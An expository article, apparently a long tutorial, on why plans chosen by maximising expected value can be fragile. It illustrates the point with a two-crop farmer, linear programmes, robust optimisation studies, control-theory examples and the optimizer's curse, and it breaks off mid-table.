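# Maximisation criteria and extreme solutions: why optimal-looking plans can be fragile

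## What makes a plan optimal, extreme, fragile or robust

A maximisation criterion is a rule for choosing between courses of action by giving each one a number and taking the highest. Investors, engineers and public agencies all use some version of it, often through software that searches far more options than a person could list. These searches often produce extreme plans, which can lose much of their value when an assumption behind the calculation is slightly wrong. Decision theorists have proposed two main kinds of remedy. Risk-averse rules give up some average return for protection against bad outcomes, and truncating rules cut something off before choosing, such as the lower part of a ranked list. To compare them, we need to specify what the calculation contains and what can go wrong with it.

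### Plans, objectives and estimates

A plan, or option, is one of the courses of action under comparison. The objective is the number by which the chooser scores plans, for example profit or the lift of a wing. Since nobody knows exactly how a plan will turn out, the usual score is an average over its possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. In that theory each possible outcome x of a plan has a probability p and a utility u(x), which is a number for how much the chooser values it. The expected utility of a plan a with n possible outcomes is

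E[U(a)] = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the maximisation criterion picks the plan a with the largest E[U(a)]. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a cook who may crack an extra egg into an omelette, not knowing whether the egg is rotten. Suppose the cook values a ruined omelette at 0, a small one at 6 and a large one at 10. If the egg is fresh with probability p, adding it scores 10p and leaving it out scores 6, so the cook should add it when p is above 0.6.

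The inputs to such a sum are nearly always estimates. Ben-Haim (2024), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a lecture on choosing between imperfectly known options, writes vᵢ for the unknown true value of option i and Vᵢ for its estimate. The chooser wants the highest v but can only rank the Vs. The estimation error is Vᵢ − vᵢ. The errors of an unbiased estimate average to zero, but any single error may be large. The standard error measures the typical size of these errors.

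### The two-crop example

A farmer has a budget of 100 to divide between two crops. The estimated return is 10% on the first crop and 8% on the second. Each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the errors are independent, so knowing the error in one would not help the farmer predict the error in the other.

If the farmer spends x on the first crop and the rest on the second, the expected gain is

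0.10x + 0.08(100 − x) = 8 + 0.02x

Every unit of budget moved to the first crop adds 0.02 to the expected gain, so the maximum is at x = 100. The farmer plants only the first crop and expects to gain 10. This calculation does not include the standard error of 5 points.

The second crop has about a 39% chance of really being the better one, assuming the farmer has no other information about the crops and the errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The true difference between the returns then has a normal distribution centred on the estimated difference, 10 − 8 = 2 points. Variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(5² + 5²) = √50, or about 7.07 points. The second crop is better if the true difference is below zero, which is 2/7.07 = 0.283 standard deviations below the centre. About 39% of a normal distribution lies below that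 point.

So the farmer stakes the whole budget on a ranking that has a 39% chance of being wrong. The first crop is still the better bet on average, so a farmer who trusts the estimates and cares only about average return has no reason to plant anything else. A risk-averse farmer, who prefers the less spread-out of two gambles with the same average, might split the budget.

### Three senses of "extreme"

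Putting all 100 into one crop is extreme because it is at the limit of the allowed range. The expected gain rises in a straight line with x, so only the budget limits x. Better measurement would not make the plan less extreme, because a farmer who knew for certain that the returns were 10% and 8% would plant the same thing.

A plan can also be extreme in its score, meaning that its estimate is the highest on a long list, whether or not the plan itself is unusual. Ben-Haim compares this to the best grade in a set of exams, which tends to come from the upper tail. Some estimates are too high by luck, and a rule that picks the highest estimate favours those. The result is the optimizer's curse: on average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). More precise estimates do reduce this shortfall.

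The remaining sense concerns the range over which anyone has checked the calculation. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for finding good designs from a fixed set of past measurements, as in protein engineering, where new experiments are costly. A common method fits a neural network to the measured designs to predict how new ones will perform. It then changes a starting design in small steps, each chosen to raise the predicted score. This basic procedure does not keep the search near the measured designs. Far from them, the predictions can be much too high, and the search moves towards these overestimates. The problem is worse when the data hardly cover the kind of design that performs best, a possibility that *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) treats as the key difficulty of the field.

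Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this because they check the model on randomly picked designs, which are unlike the ones the search selects. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) points out that a search for wing designs tends to select shapes that are rare or absent in the data, because prediction errors there make them look better than they are. Its method rejects any candidate wing whose distance from its 20 nearest neighbours among the known designs exceeds a fixed threshold.

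*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the same problem for measurable stand-ins for a goal. It compares the difference between noisy scores and failure outside the familiar range to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Noise is fairly easy to allow for in advance, but a sharp change of behaviour beyond the data is harder to anticipate, and more data from the familiar range may not reveal it.

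One plan can be extreme in all these ways at once. Suppose the 10% estimate came from farms that gave the first crop at most a third of their land. Planting it everywhere would exhaust the budget, rely on the highest estimate, and give the crop a larger share of the land than anyone has tried, at which pests might spread differently.

### Fragile and robust, with respect to what

A plan is fragile if it loses much of its value when an assumption is slightly wrong, and robust if it keeps most of its value over a stated range of errors. The range must be stated because a system can be robust to one disturbance and fragile to another. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define a system as robust when one of its properties stays the same under a set of perturbations, and they insist on naming both the property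 and the perturbations.

In *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, Khammash (2016) uses the 741 operational amplifier, a standard electronic component, to show how a system can be robust to changes in some parameters and fragile to changes in others. The amplifier is connected so that part of its output feeds back into its input. Khammash measures sensitivity as the percentage change in output for each 1% change in a parameter. Sensitivity is close to zero for the transistor circuit's internal parameters, which vary considerably in practice. For the two resistors in the feedback loop, it is about 0.91 in magnitude, so a 1% error in either resistor changes the output by about 0.91%. Engineers accept this fragility because accurate resistors are much easier to make than stable high-gain amplifiers.

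Small errors in the data can damage a finely tuned plan. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, used 300 past monthly returns to find the mix of ten assets with the lowest probability of loss for each required average return. They then changed each recorded return by a random factor of at most 1%. The probability of loss rose by as much as 5–6% for the portfolios that were optimal on the original data. This was a single random trial, though they call such results typical.

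The distance between a plan and the point at which it fails is its margin, and Ben-Haim has a way to calculate it. The chooser sets a required return, and the robustness of a plan is the largest error, counted in standard errors, that the plan can absorb and still meet the requirement. For a single crop this is

robustness = (estimated return − required return) / standard error

If the farmer needs at least 5%, the first crop scores (10 − 5)/5 = 1, so its true return can fall one standard error short of the estimate before the plan fails. A mixed plan's score depends on which errors the farmer wants to guard against. One version of the formula allows both crops to fall short by the full amount at once. Another limits the combined error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors), so a larger shortfall in one crop reduces the shortfall allowed in the other.

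| Plan | Estimated return | Robustness if both crops can do their worst together | Robustness if the combined error is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first crop | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half in each | 9% | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| All in the second crop | 8% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Splitting the budget is less robust than planting only the first crop under the first description of the errors, which better fits a drought that hits both crops. It is more robust under the second, which better fits unrelated pests. Robustness also depends on the required return. If the farmer requires the full 10%, planting only the first crop has zero robustness, because any shortfall breaks the requirement.

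### Risk and uncertainty

All this takes the standard error of 5 points as given, but such numbers aren't always available. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where the distribution is unknown, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group of similar ones.

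The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, and most would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. The first choice requires black to be less likely than red, which has a probability of one third. The second requires yellow to be less likely than red, so the probability of black must be above one third. People seem to be avoiding the bets with unknown odds.

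Unknown odds also make the criterion itself hard to apply. The bet on red is worth $33 on average, but the bet on black is worth anything from $0 to $67, depending on the mixture. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that an action that maximises expected utility under some probabilities in the range will not do so under others. Maximising expected utility then no longer picks out a plan, and the chooser needs a further rule.

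The farmer's 39% is a measure of risk, and its accuracy depends on the standard error used to calculate it. If the standard error were 1 point, the chance that the second crop is better would be about 8%. At 10 points it would be about 44%. A farmer who can't say which standard error is right faces uncertainty in Knight's sense.

Sometimes the only information available about a quantity is its range. The diet problem, an old exercise in optimisation, is to find the cheapest set of foods that meets a person's nutritional needs. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) points out that the vitamin C in 100 grams of apple runs from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety, so a diet planned around the richest apple could provide less than a tenth of the vitamin C expected from apples. A diet designed to meet those needs across the whole range costs somewhat more than one based on a single figure.

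### What truncation cuts

"Truncation" means cutting something off, and writers on choice apply the word to different things.

A maximisation criterion may be used to narrow the list of options. A farmer with twenty possible crops could rank them by estimated return and keep the best five. The final choice need not be the top-ranked crop. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the top share of an ordinary range of options.

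A rule may instead cut the distribution of outcomes for a single plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers would treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake, so the farmer would leave a one-in-a-million locust plague out of the sum. A tail average discards the ordinary years and averages over the worst share of cases, where the plague would count most. The two methods therefore push the choice in different directions.

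In breeding and evolutionary biology, truncation applies to a population and repeats every generation. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, simulated populations in which only the top T% of individuals, ranked by accumulated payoff, became parents of the next generation. Everyone above the cut had the same chance of producing offspring. Under the common alternative, proportional selection, an individual's chance of being a parent is proportional to its payoff. In a population of two with payoffs of 10 and 5, proportional selection makes the stronger individual the parent of each offspring with probability 10/15, or two thirds. Truncation at the top half makes it the parent of every offspring, and would still do so if its payoff were 5.1.

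## Why the best plan on paper leaves no margin for error

The two-crop farmer's plan is limited only by the budget, but planning software applies the same maximisation criterion to problems with thousands of variables and limits. Many of those limits depend on estimates, such as how much water a crop needs. A plan that reaches a limit has no margin there, so it fails if the estimate is even slightly too favourable.

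### Why a linear objective leads to a corner

In a linear programme, the objective and all the constraints are linear: doubling the spending on a crop doubles both its return and its use of water. Suppose the farmer also has 150 units of water. Each unit of budget spent on the first crop needs 2 units of water, and each unit spent on the second needs 1. With x and y for the spending on the two crops, the problem is

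maximise 0.10x + 0.08y

subject to x + y ≤ 100, 2x + y ≤ 150, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

On a graph, the permitted plans fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (75, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 100).

A plan well inside this area spends 30 on each crop and has an expected gain of 5.4. Each extra unit spent on the first crop adds 0.10, however much of it the farmer already grows, so there is no reason to stop before something runs out. Water runs out first, at x = 60, where the gain is 8.4. The farmer can still improve the plan by moving along the water limit. Spending one unit less on the first crop frees enough water to spend two more on the second, which changes the gain by −0.10 + 0.16 = +0.06. Every such trade adds the same amount, so the farmer repeats it until the budget also runs out, at (50, 50), where the gain is 9. Beyond that point, the budget allows only one unit more of the second crop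 for each unit less of the first, and each swap would lose 0.02.

When the objective is linear, no plan in a bounded area with flat sides can beat the best corner. Every plan in the area is a weighted average of the corners, so its value is the same weighted average of the corners' values, which here are 0, 7.5, 9 and 8. An average can't exceed the largest number in it. If two corners tie for the best value, every plan on the side between them is equally good.

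At (50, 50) the farmer uses all the budget and all the water. If the first crop needs 2.02 units of water instead of 2, the plan needs 151 units and the farmer has only 150. Any upward error breaks the plan, so if upward and downward errors are equally likely, the plan has a 50% chance of failing. In a problem with n variables, at least n constraints meet at each corner, so a large problem can have many constraints with nothing to spare. If ten of them had independent errors of this kind, the chance of all ten holding would be 1 in 1,024.

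The same corner is quite robust to errors in the returns. If the first crop returns 10%, (50, 50) stays the best plan as long as the second returns between 5% and 10%.

A farmer who leaves a margin by assuming the first crop needs 2.1 units of water would spend about 45.5 on that crop and 54.5 on the second. The expected gain falls by only about 1%, from 9 to 8.91, and the plan survives any error of up to 5% in the first crop's water need.

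### Small errors in 90 test problems

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) solved 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a well-known library of test problems, using the recorded data. They then changed the data slightly and checked whether each optimal plan still satisfied the constraints.

In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) had to decide which numbers were uncertain. They treated the coefficients of equality constraints as exact, along with simple numbers (fractions with denominators up to 100). A coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem. They took a coefficient such as −15.79081 to be a measurement or a forecast, which nobody is likely to know to seven digits.

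*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) examines PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.387. In the optimal plan, the sum equals this minimum to within the computer's precision. If the uncertain weights are off by up to 0.1%, the sum can fall short by 104.9, or about 450% of the required amount.

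That is the worst case, with every coefficient wrong in the most damaging direction. Random errors were nearly as bad. In 1,000 trials with errors of up to 0.1%, the plan violated the constraint about half the time, and in 18% of trials the violation exceeded 150%. The book gives the mean violation as 125%, which appears to average only the failed trials, since counting the others as zero would give about half as much.

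Such large numbers arise because the published solution relies on two large quantities almost cancelling. One term of the sum contributes about 104,958 and the others together subtract about 104,935, which leaves the required 23.4. The coefficient of the positive term is exactly 1, but the others are uncertain, and a 0.1% error in them could cause a shortfall of about 105. That is large compared with the requirement but tiny compared with the two quantities, so its seriousness depends on what the constraint represents. If the constraint is a promise to deliver 23.4 tonnes of net output, the plan could end with a net loss of more than 81 tonnes.

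Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used smaller errors, of 0.01%, across the whole library. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal plan then violated some constraint by more than 50%. In six of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. (That last figure can't come from constraint 372, which errors of 0.01% could make fall short by at most 45%.) In the other 77 problems, violations stayed below 50%, so most of the optimal plans survived errors of this size reasonably well. But a planner can't tell from the optimal value alone which kind of problem they have.

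The remedy was to find the best plan that satisfies the constraints for all data within a stated range. For errors of 0.1%, Ben-Tal and colleagues report that this worsened the objective by less than 1% in every NETLIB problem. The fragile plans were therefore only slightly better on paper than plans with a margin. A maximisation criterion still selects them because it ranks plans only by the objective, so even a tiny advantage there outweighs any margin.

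A margin can require a much larger sacrifice than that. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 paper also describes an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring so that the antenna responds at a level close to 1 in the wanted directions and as little as possible in the others. On paper, the best design has an unwanted response of 0.018. When each ring's amplification had random errors of up to 0.1%, the unwanted response in a sample of 100 antennas ranged from 97 to 536. Such small errors can have this effect only if the absolute values of the 40 amplification factors add up to at least 170,000, so they too must nearly cancel.

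A design that allows for errors in carrying it out has an unwanted response of 0.065, more than three times that of the best design on paper. Its unwanted response stayed at about 0.065 under errors of 0.1% and rose only to 0.071 under errors of 2%. Errors in carrying out a design have the same effect as errors in the data. For example, planting 1% too much of a crop takes as much extra water as planting the right amount of a crop that needs 1% more water than expected.

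### Flat tops and cliff edges

Many optimal plans are not fragile. If the value changes smoothly and the best plan is inside the permitted range, a small error costs very little, because a smooth curve is level at its top. Let V(x) be the value of a setting x, and let x* be the best setting. For a small error d,

V(x* + d) ≈ V(x*) + V′(x*)d + ½V″(x*)d²

Here V′ is the slope, which is zero at the top, and V″ is the curvature, which is negative there. The loss is therefore about ½|V″|d², so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

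For example, if the value is 100 − (x − 10)², the curvature has size 2 and the loss is d², so an error of 0.1 reduces the value by 0.01. Another value might rise as 10x until x = 10 and then drop to zero, like the profit from loading a lorry that must cross a weak bridge. Its maximum is also 100 at x = 10, but an overshoot of 0.1 reduces it to zero.

The table shows what happens if the actual setting misses the intended one by a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1.

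| Value | Average when aiming at 10 | Best aim | Average at the best aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − (x − 10)² | 99.7 | 10 | 99.7 |
| 10x up to x = 10, then zero | 47.5 | 9 | 90 |

Near the cliff, aiming one unit short removes all risk of failure and nearly doubles the average. On the smooth curve, the same precaution would only lose value, so a routine safety margin is not always an improvement. In the cliff case, maximising the average also gives an aim of 9, if the calculation includes the error.

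A plan can be fragile even if its value changes smoothly around the optimum. If the value is 100 − 10,000(x − 10)², an error of 0.1 in x reduces it from 100 to zero. The formula is also reliable only near the maximum, so it can miss a sudden drop in value a short distance away.

### A controller that tolerates a 1% error

In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published an example in which the point of failure can be as close to the optimum as one likes. The example uses linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a standard method for steering a system subject to random disturbances. The designer specifies a linear model of the system, the strength of the noise, and a penalty for deviations and for control effort. The method gives the controller with the lowest average penalty.

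When such a controller can measure every variable in the system, the system is guaranteed to stay stable even if it responds to commands half as strongly as the model assumes, or any amount more strongly. Doyle showed that no guaranteed margin for error remains when the controller has to estimate the variables from partial and noisy measurements.

His system has two variables, whose rates of change are

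x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

The controller's command is u, and w is a random disturbance of strength σ that affects both variables. The gain m is how strongly the system responds to commands, and the controller is designed for m = 1. Without control, both variables grow exponentially. The controller measures only x₁, with some noise, and minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². A larger q puts more weight on deviations relative to effort.

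Two numbers describe the optimal controller. The first, f = 2 + √(4 + q), sets how hard it reacts to its estimate of the two variables. The second, d = 2 + √(4 + σ), sets how much each new measurement changes that estimate. For the system to be stable, both of these conditions must hold:

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

With q = σ = 60, both square roots are 8, so d = f = 10 and df = 100. The first condition becomes m < 1.01, so deviations grow without limit if the system responds just over 1% more strongly than the model assumes. The second becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, or m > 0.92. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the complete stability test fails when the gain is about 7% too low. With the same q, a controller that could measure both variables would keep the system stable at any gain above 0.2.

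The upper margin is 1/(df), so it shrinks as the designer puts more weight on accuracy (larger q) or expects stronger disturbances (larger σ). Even when q and σ are close to zero, df is about 16 and the margin is only about 6%.

A wrong gain affects stability in the same way as an error in the strength of the controller's command. Near the optimum, the average cost varies smoothly with that strength, so the half-curvature rule applies to very small errors. The rule offers little protection here because the cost becomes infinite about 1% away from the optimum.

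The example disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often optimal controllers have poor margins. The result depends largely on the assumption that the disturbance affects both variables equally. Suppose the designer sets q = 1 and assumes instead that a very strong disturbance, with σ equal to a million, enters only x₂, where the command also enters. The optimal controller for that model tolerates a gain about six times the assumed one. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise to the model to regain some margin, and advised designers to test the margins of each design.

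### A forest planned for the expected sparks

Doyle later worked with the physicist Jean Carlson on what happens to systems that designers or natural selection have tuned to particular hazards. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they explain their idea with a model of forest fires. The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one square. If that square has a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. The forester knows how likely a spark is at each square and arranges the trees to maximise the yield.

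If the forester plants at random, the yield at first rises with the number of trees. Beyond a critical density, most of the trees belong to one connected cluster, and a single spark can destroy nearly all of them. Planned forests can be much denser. In one version of the model, Carlson and Doyle placed trees one at a time, each on the square that added most to the expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9. This produced compact patches separated by lines of empty squares, which act as firebreaks. Empty squares produce no timber, so the plan has many firebreaks where sparks are likely and few where they are rare.

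Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best patch size for a version of the model with continuous land instead of a grid. In two dimensions, the area of a patch should be proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the probability of a spark per unit of land. If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one part of the forest, the patches there should be 100 times larger.

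Suppose, for example, that sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one half of a forest than in the other. Firebreaks divide the forest into patches that each cover 0.1% of it in the risky half and 10% in the quiet half. The expected loss to fire is then about 0.11% of the forest. If sparks start to fall evenly over both halves, while the trees and firebreaks stay the same, the expected loss rises to about 5%, or 46 times as much.

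Carlson and Doyle found a similar reversal in a forest planned for concentrated sparks. When the sparks were spread evenly instead, large fires became more frequent than small ones. Planned forests are also sensitive to flaws in construction, because one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next patch. A randomly planted forest yields less, but it does equally well wherever the sparks fall, and an extra tree makes little difference.

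Carlson and Doyle use flow in pipes as a physical example of the same trade-off. In smooth, straight pipes, water can keep flowing without turbulence up to a Reynolds number (a measure that rises with the speed of the flow) of about 100,000. In rough or twisting pipes, turbulence starts below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water at the same pressure, but slight roughness or vibration can greatly affect its flow. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, looked for this combination of robustness and fragility in three models of the cell cycle. They report that the fragile mechanisms are targets of treatments in clinical cancer trials.

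Newman and colleagues add that a forest with the highest average yield can have disastrous fires even when the forester is right about everything. In their two-dimensional solution, the chance of a fire larger than a given area s falls as s^(−3/2), so a fire ten times larger is only about 32 times rarer. Under a normal distribution, very large fires would practically never happen. When they planned for a risk-averse forester on a 128 by 128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, and very large fires became much rarer.

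As in the NETLIB problems, accepting a slightly worse objective value added a lot of protection. Newman and colleagues conjecture that the smaller patches would also limit the damage from a gap in a firebreak or from sparks in unexpected places. Similarly, Carlson and Doyle write that engineers often stop short of the peak yield to allow for design flaws.

The model is a poor guide to real forests. Carlson and Doyle describe its connection with forest management as remote at best, and Newman and colleagues note that large fires are considerably more common in real data than the s^(−3/2) rule implies. But the model does show that a plan can become fragile because it makes good use of information about expected hazards. The forester saves timber by leaving out firebreaks where sparks are rare, so an unexpected spark does the most damage there.

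### Controllers designed to be robust

Engineers responded to the weaknesses of optimal control with robust control, which protects against errors in the system model. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, recalls that many saw robust control as a reaction against optimal control, though by then the two had largely merged. Robust designs are still optimal for some criterion. H-infinity control, for instance, minimises the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance.

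Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal*, examined errors in the controller, which arise because computers round its coefficients and electronic components never match their specifications exactly. Using published examples, they argued that several optimal and robust design methods, including H-infinity, can produce controllers that make the system unstable after a minute change in their coefficients. On this view, a design made robust to errors in the system could still fail because of small errors in the controller.

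The control engineer Pertti Mäkilä objected the following year in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). He argued that the problem was already well known, that the examples were badly chosen, and that either a different criterion or a different implementation would fix it. In a reply published with the comment, Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point.

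In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio later recalculated the examples and found that the original measure had greatly exaggerated the fragility. Keel and Bhattacharyya had treated the coefficients as a single vector, found the smallest change to that vector that caused instability, and divided the length of that change by the length of the vector. They interpreted this ratio as the percentage error that each coefficient could tolerate.

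The original measure, which divides the length of the shortest harmful change by the length of the whole coefficient vector, goes wrong when the coefficients differ greatly in size. In a controller for a magnetic suspension system, some coefficients are in the thousands and the largest is nearly 10¹⁸. The shortest harmful change had a length of about 1,179, so the measure gave a tolerance of about 0.00000000000015%. But nearly all of that change fell on one coefficient with a value of about 1,468, which had to change by 80%. When Moreira and Basilio limited every coefficient to the same percentage error, the tolerance was 6.58%.

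The fragility was real in another example, a controller designed to maximise the upper gain margin, which is the factor by which the gain can rise before the system becomes unstable. The original controller tolerated errors of only 0.0377% in its coefficients, and a version that corrected a calculation mistake tolerated 0.14%. The design allowed the gain to rise by a factor of 3.5, but a fall of about 0.35% made the system unstable. Moreira and Basilio replaced the criterion with one that also accounts for falls in the gain and for delays. The new controller tolerated gains from about 25% too low to 50% too high, and coefficient errors of up to 14.2%.

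They conclude that the criterion and its weights cause the fragility, not optimisation itself. In a case study of a paper machine, Paattilammi and Makila's *Fragility and robustness* (1999) also links fragility to the choice of criterion and the form in which engineers implement the controller. The example supports them, since changing the criterion removed the fragility. It also fits Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning, because the first design looked excellent by the designer's chosen criterion.

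A sensible criterion can still lead to a fragile optimum. *Maximizing the Closed Loop Asymptotic Decay Rate for the Two-Mass-Spring Control Problem* looks for a controller that makes the vibrations of two masses joined by a spring die away as fast as possible. The motion has six components, each with its own rate of decay, and the slowest sets the overall rate. At the optimum, all six rates equal 0.7746. Rounding the controller's coefficients to five significant digits spreads the rates apart, and the slowest falls to 0.662, about 15% lower.

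This happens because the decay rates come from the roots of a sixth-degree equation. When all six roots are equal, a small change ε in the equation typically moves them by about the sixth root of ε, so a change of 0.00001 moves them by about 0.15. At a smooth peak, an error of 0.00001 would lower the value by only on the order of its square, or one part in ten billion. The system remains stable in this case, so the value does not jump, but it falls very steeply right next to the optimum.

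More recent work applies the question to controllers that engineers compute from recorded data without first building a model. If a linear system is known exactly and the controller can measure all its variables, any controller that stabilises the system tolerates some error in the controller's coefficients. But noisy data fit many possible systems, and the designer wants a controller that stabilises all of them. Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025), in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, identify the conditions under which this guarantee has no margin, so that any change in the controller, however small, destabilises some system that fits the data. They also give a way to calculate fragility from the data and to find the controller that is least fragile by that measure.

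## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A plan can have a comfortable margin on every constraint and still return less than its estimate, because of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described. A short proof shows why this can happen even when the estimates are unbiased.

### How choosing creates a bias

Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option with the highest true value "best". With V for an estimate and v for a true value, as before,

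V(chosen) − v(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − v(best) ≥ V(best) − v(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the right-hand inequality because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, then takes averages. The last expression is the error for the same option however the errors fall, so it averages zero. The error of the chosen option is always at least as large, so its average can't be negative. That average is positive whenever another option has some chance of getting a higher estimate than the best one.

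For two options with independent normal errors, the one with the higher estimate is overestimated by θφ(δ/θ) on average. Here δ is the true difference between the options, θ is the standard deviation of the difference between their estimates, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose the farmer's two crops truly return 10% and 8%, and the farmer tests them again with a standard error of 5 points each. Then δ is 2, θ is √50, or about 7.07, and the crop with the higher estimate looks 2.7 points better than it is, on average.

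### How large the overestimate is

If n options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal, the error in the highest estimate is the largest of n random draws. All n errors fall below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that any one of them does. This gives the following average errors for the highest estimate, in standard errors.

| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
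|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

With 100 equally good crops and a standard error of 5 points, the farmer's top estimate would be about 12.5 points too high. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of crops because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. It can grow much faster when errors have heavier tails.

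Real options differ in value, which reduces the overestimate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, each estimated with a standard error of 1. A mistake in the simulation made the overestimates in their 2006 paper wrong, and they published a correction in 2007.

| Separation Δ | Overestimate in the 2006 paper (wrong) | Corrected overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
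|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse therefore weakens much more slowly than the original paper suggested. Even when the options are a full standard error apart, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by about half a standard error.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field, which might all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. In their simplest case, two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of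 the time, so the option with the higher estimate is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always match, the average overestimate is zero.

### Disappointment and bad choices

An overestimate is a fault in the forecast, and the choice itself may still be right. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two with an identity:

disappointment = (winning estimate − true value of the best option) + regret

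Disappointment is how far the chosen option's value falls short of its estimate, and regret is how far it falls short of the best option's value. The wrong figures in Smith and Winkler's paper seem to be disappointment minus regret, which is how far the chosen option's estimate exceeds the best option's value. At a separation of 1.0, the wrong figure is 0.22, and adding the average regret of about 0.32 gives the corrected 0.54.

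Disappointment can be large even when there is no regret. If all the options are equally good, the overestimate is at its largest, but no choice can be wrong. In the two-crop trial, the farmer picks the worse crop 39% of the time and loses 2 points each time, so the average regret is 0.78 points. The average disappointment is 2.7 points.

The statistician Andrew Gelman drew the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, a July 2026 blog post. His example is a decision tree in which chance leads to one of many branches, each ending in a choice between two options. An analyst who takes the better-looking option in every branch and averages the estimates for those options will overstate the value of the whole tree. Gelman uses "curse" to mean this overestimate, not the decisions.

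Whether the decisions are sound depends on how precise the estimates are. Suppose the farmer knows from long experience that the true returns on crops average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. This knowledge is called a prior, and Smith and Winkler recommend combining it with each new estimate. When both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best guess at an option's true value is

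w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard error of the estimate. A less precise estimate has a smaller weight w and moves further towards the prior mean, an adjustment called shrinkage.

For both crops, w is 9/(9 + 25), or 0.26, so the estimates of 10% and 8% shrink to 6.3% and 5.8%. Their order can't change, because the same weight and prior mean apply to both, but the chance that the second crop is really better rises from 39% to 44%. The farmer should still plant the first crop but budget for 6.3% rather than 10%.

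If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the average disappointment. An unbiased estimate is correct on average for a given true value, but the chooser knows only the estimate. The shrunken figure is the average true value among options with that estimate. It is correct on average for any set of estimates, including those in which this option ranks first.

### When some estimates are less precise than others

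Choosing the plan with the highest estimate can mean choosing the wrong plan when some estimates are more precise than others. For example, two plans might come from a group whose true values average 5, with a standard deviation of 3.

| Plan | Estimate | Standard error | Weight w | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
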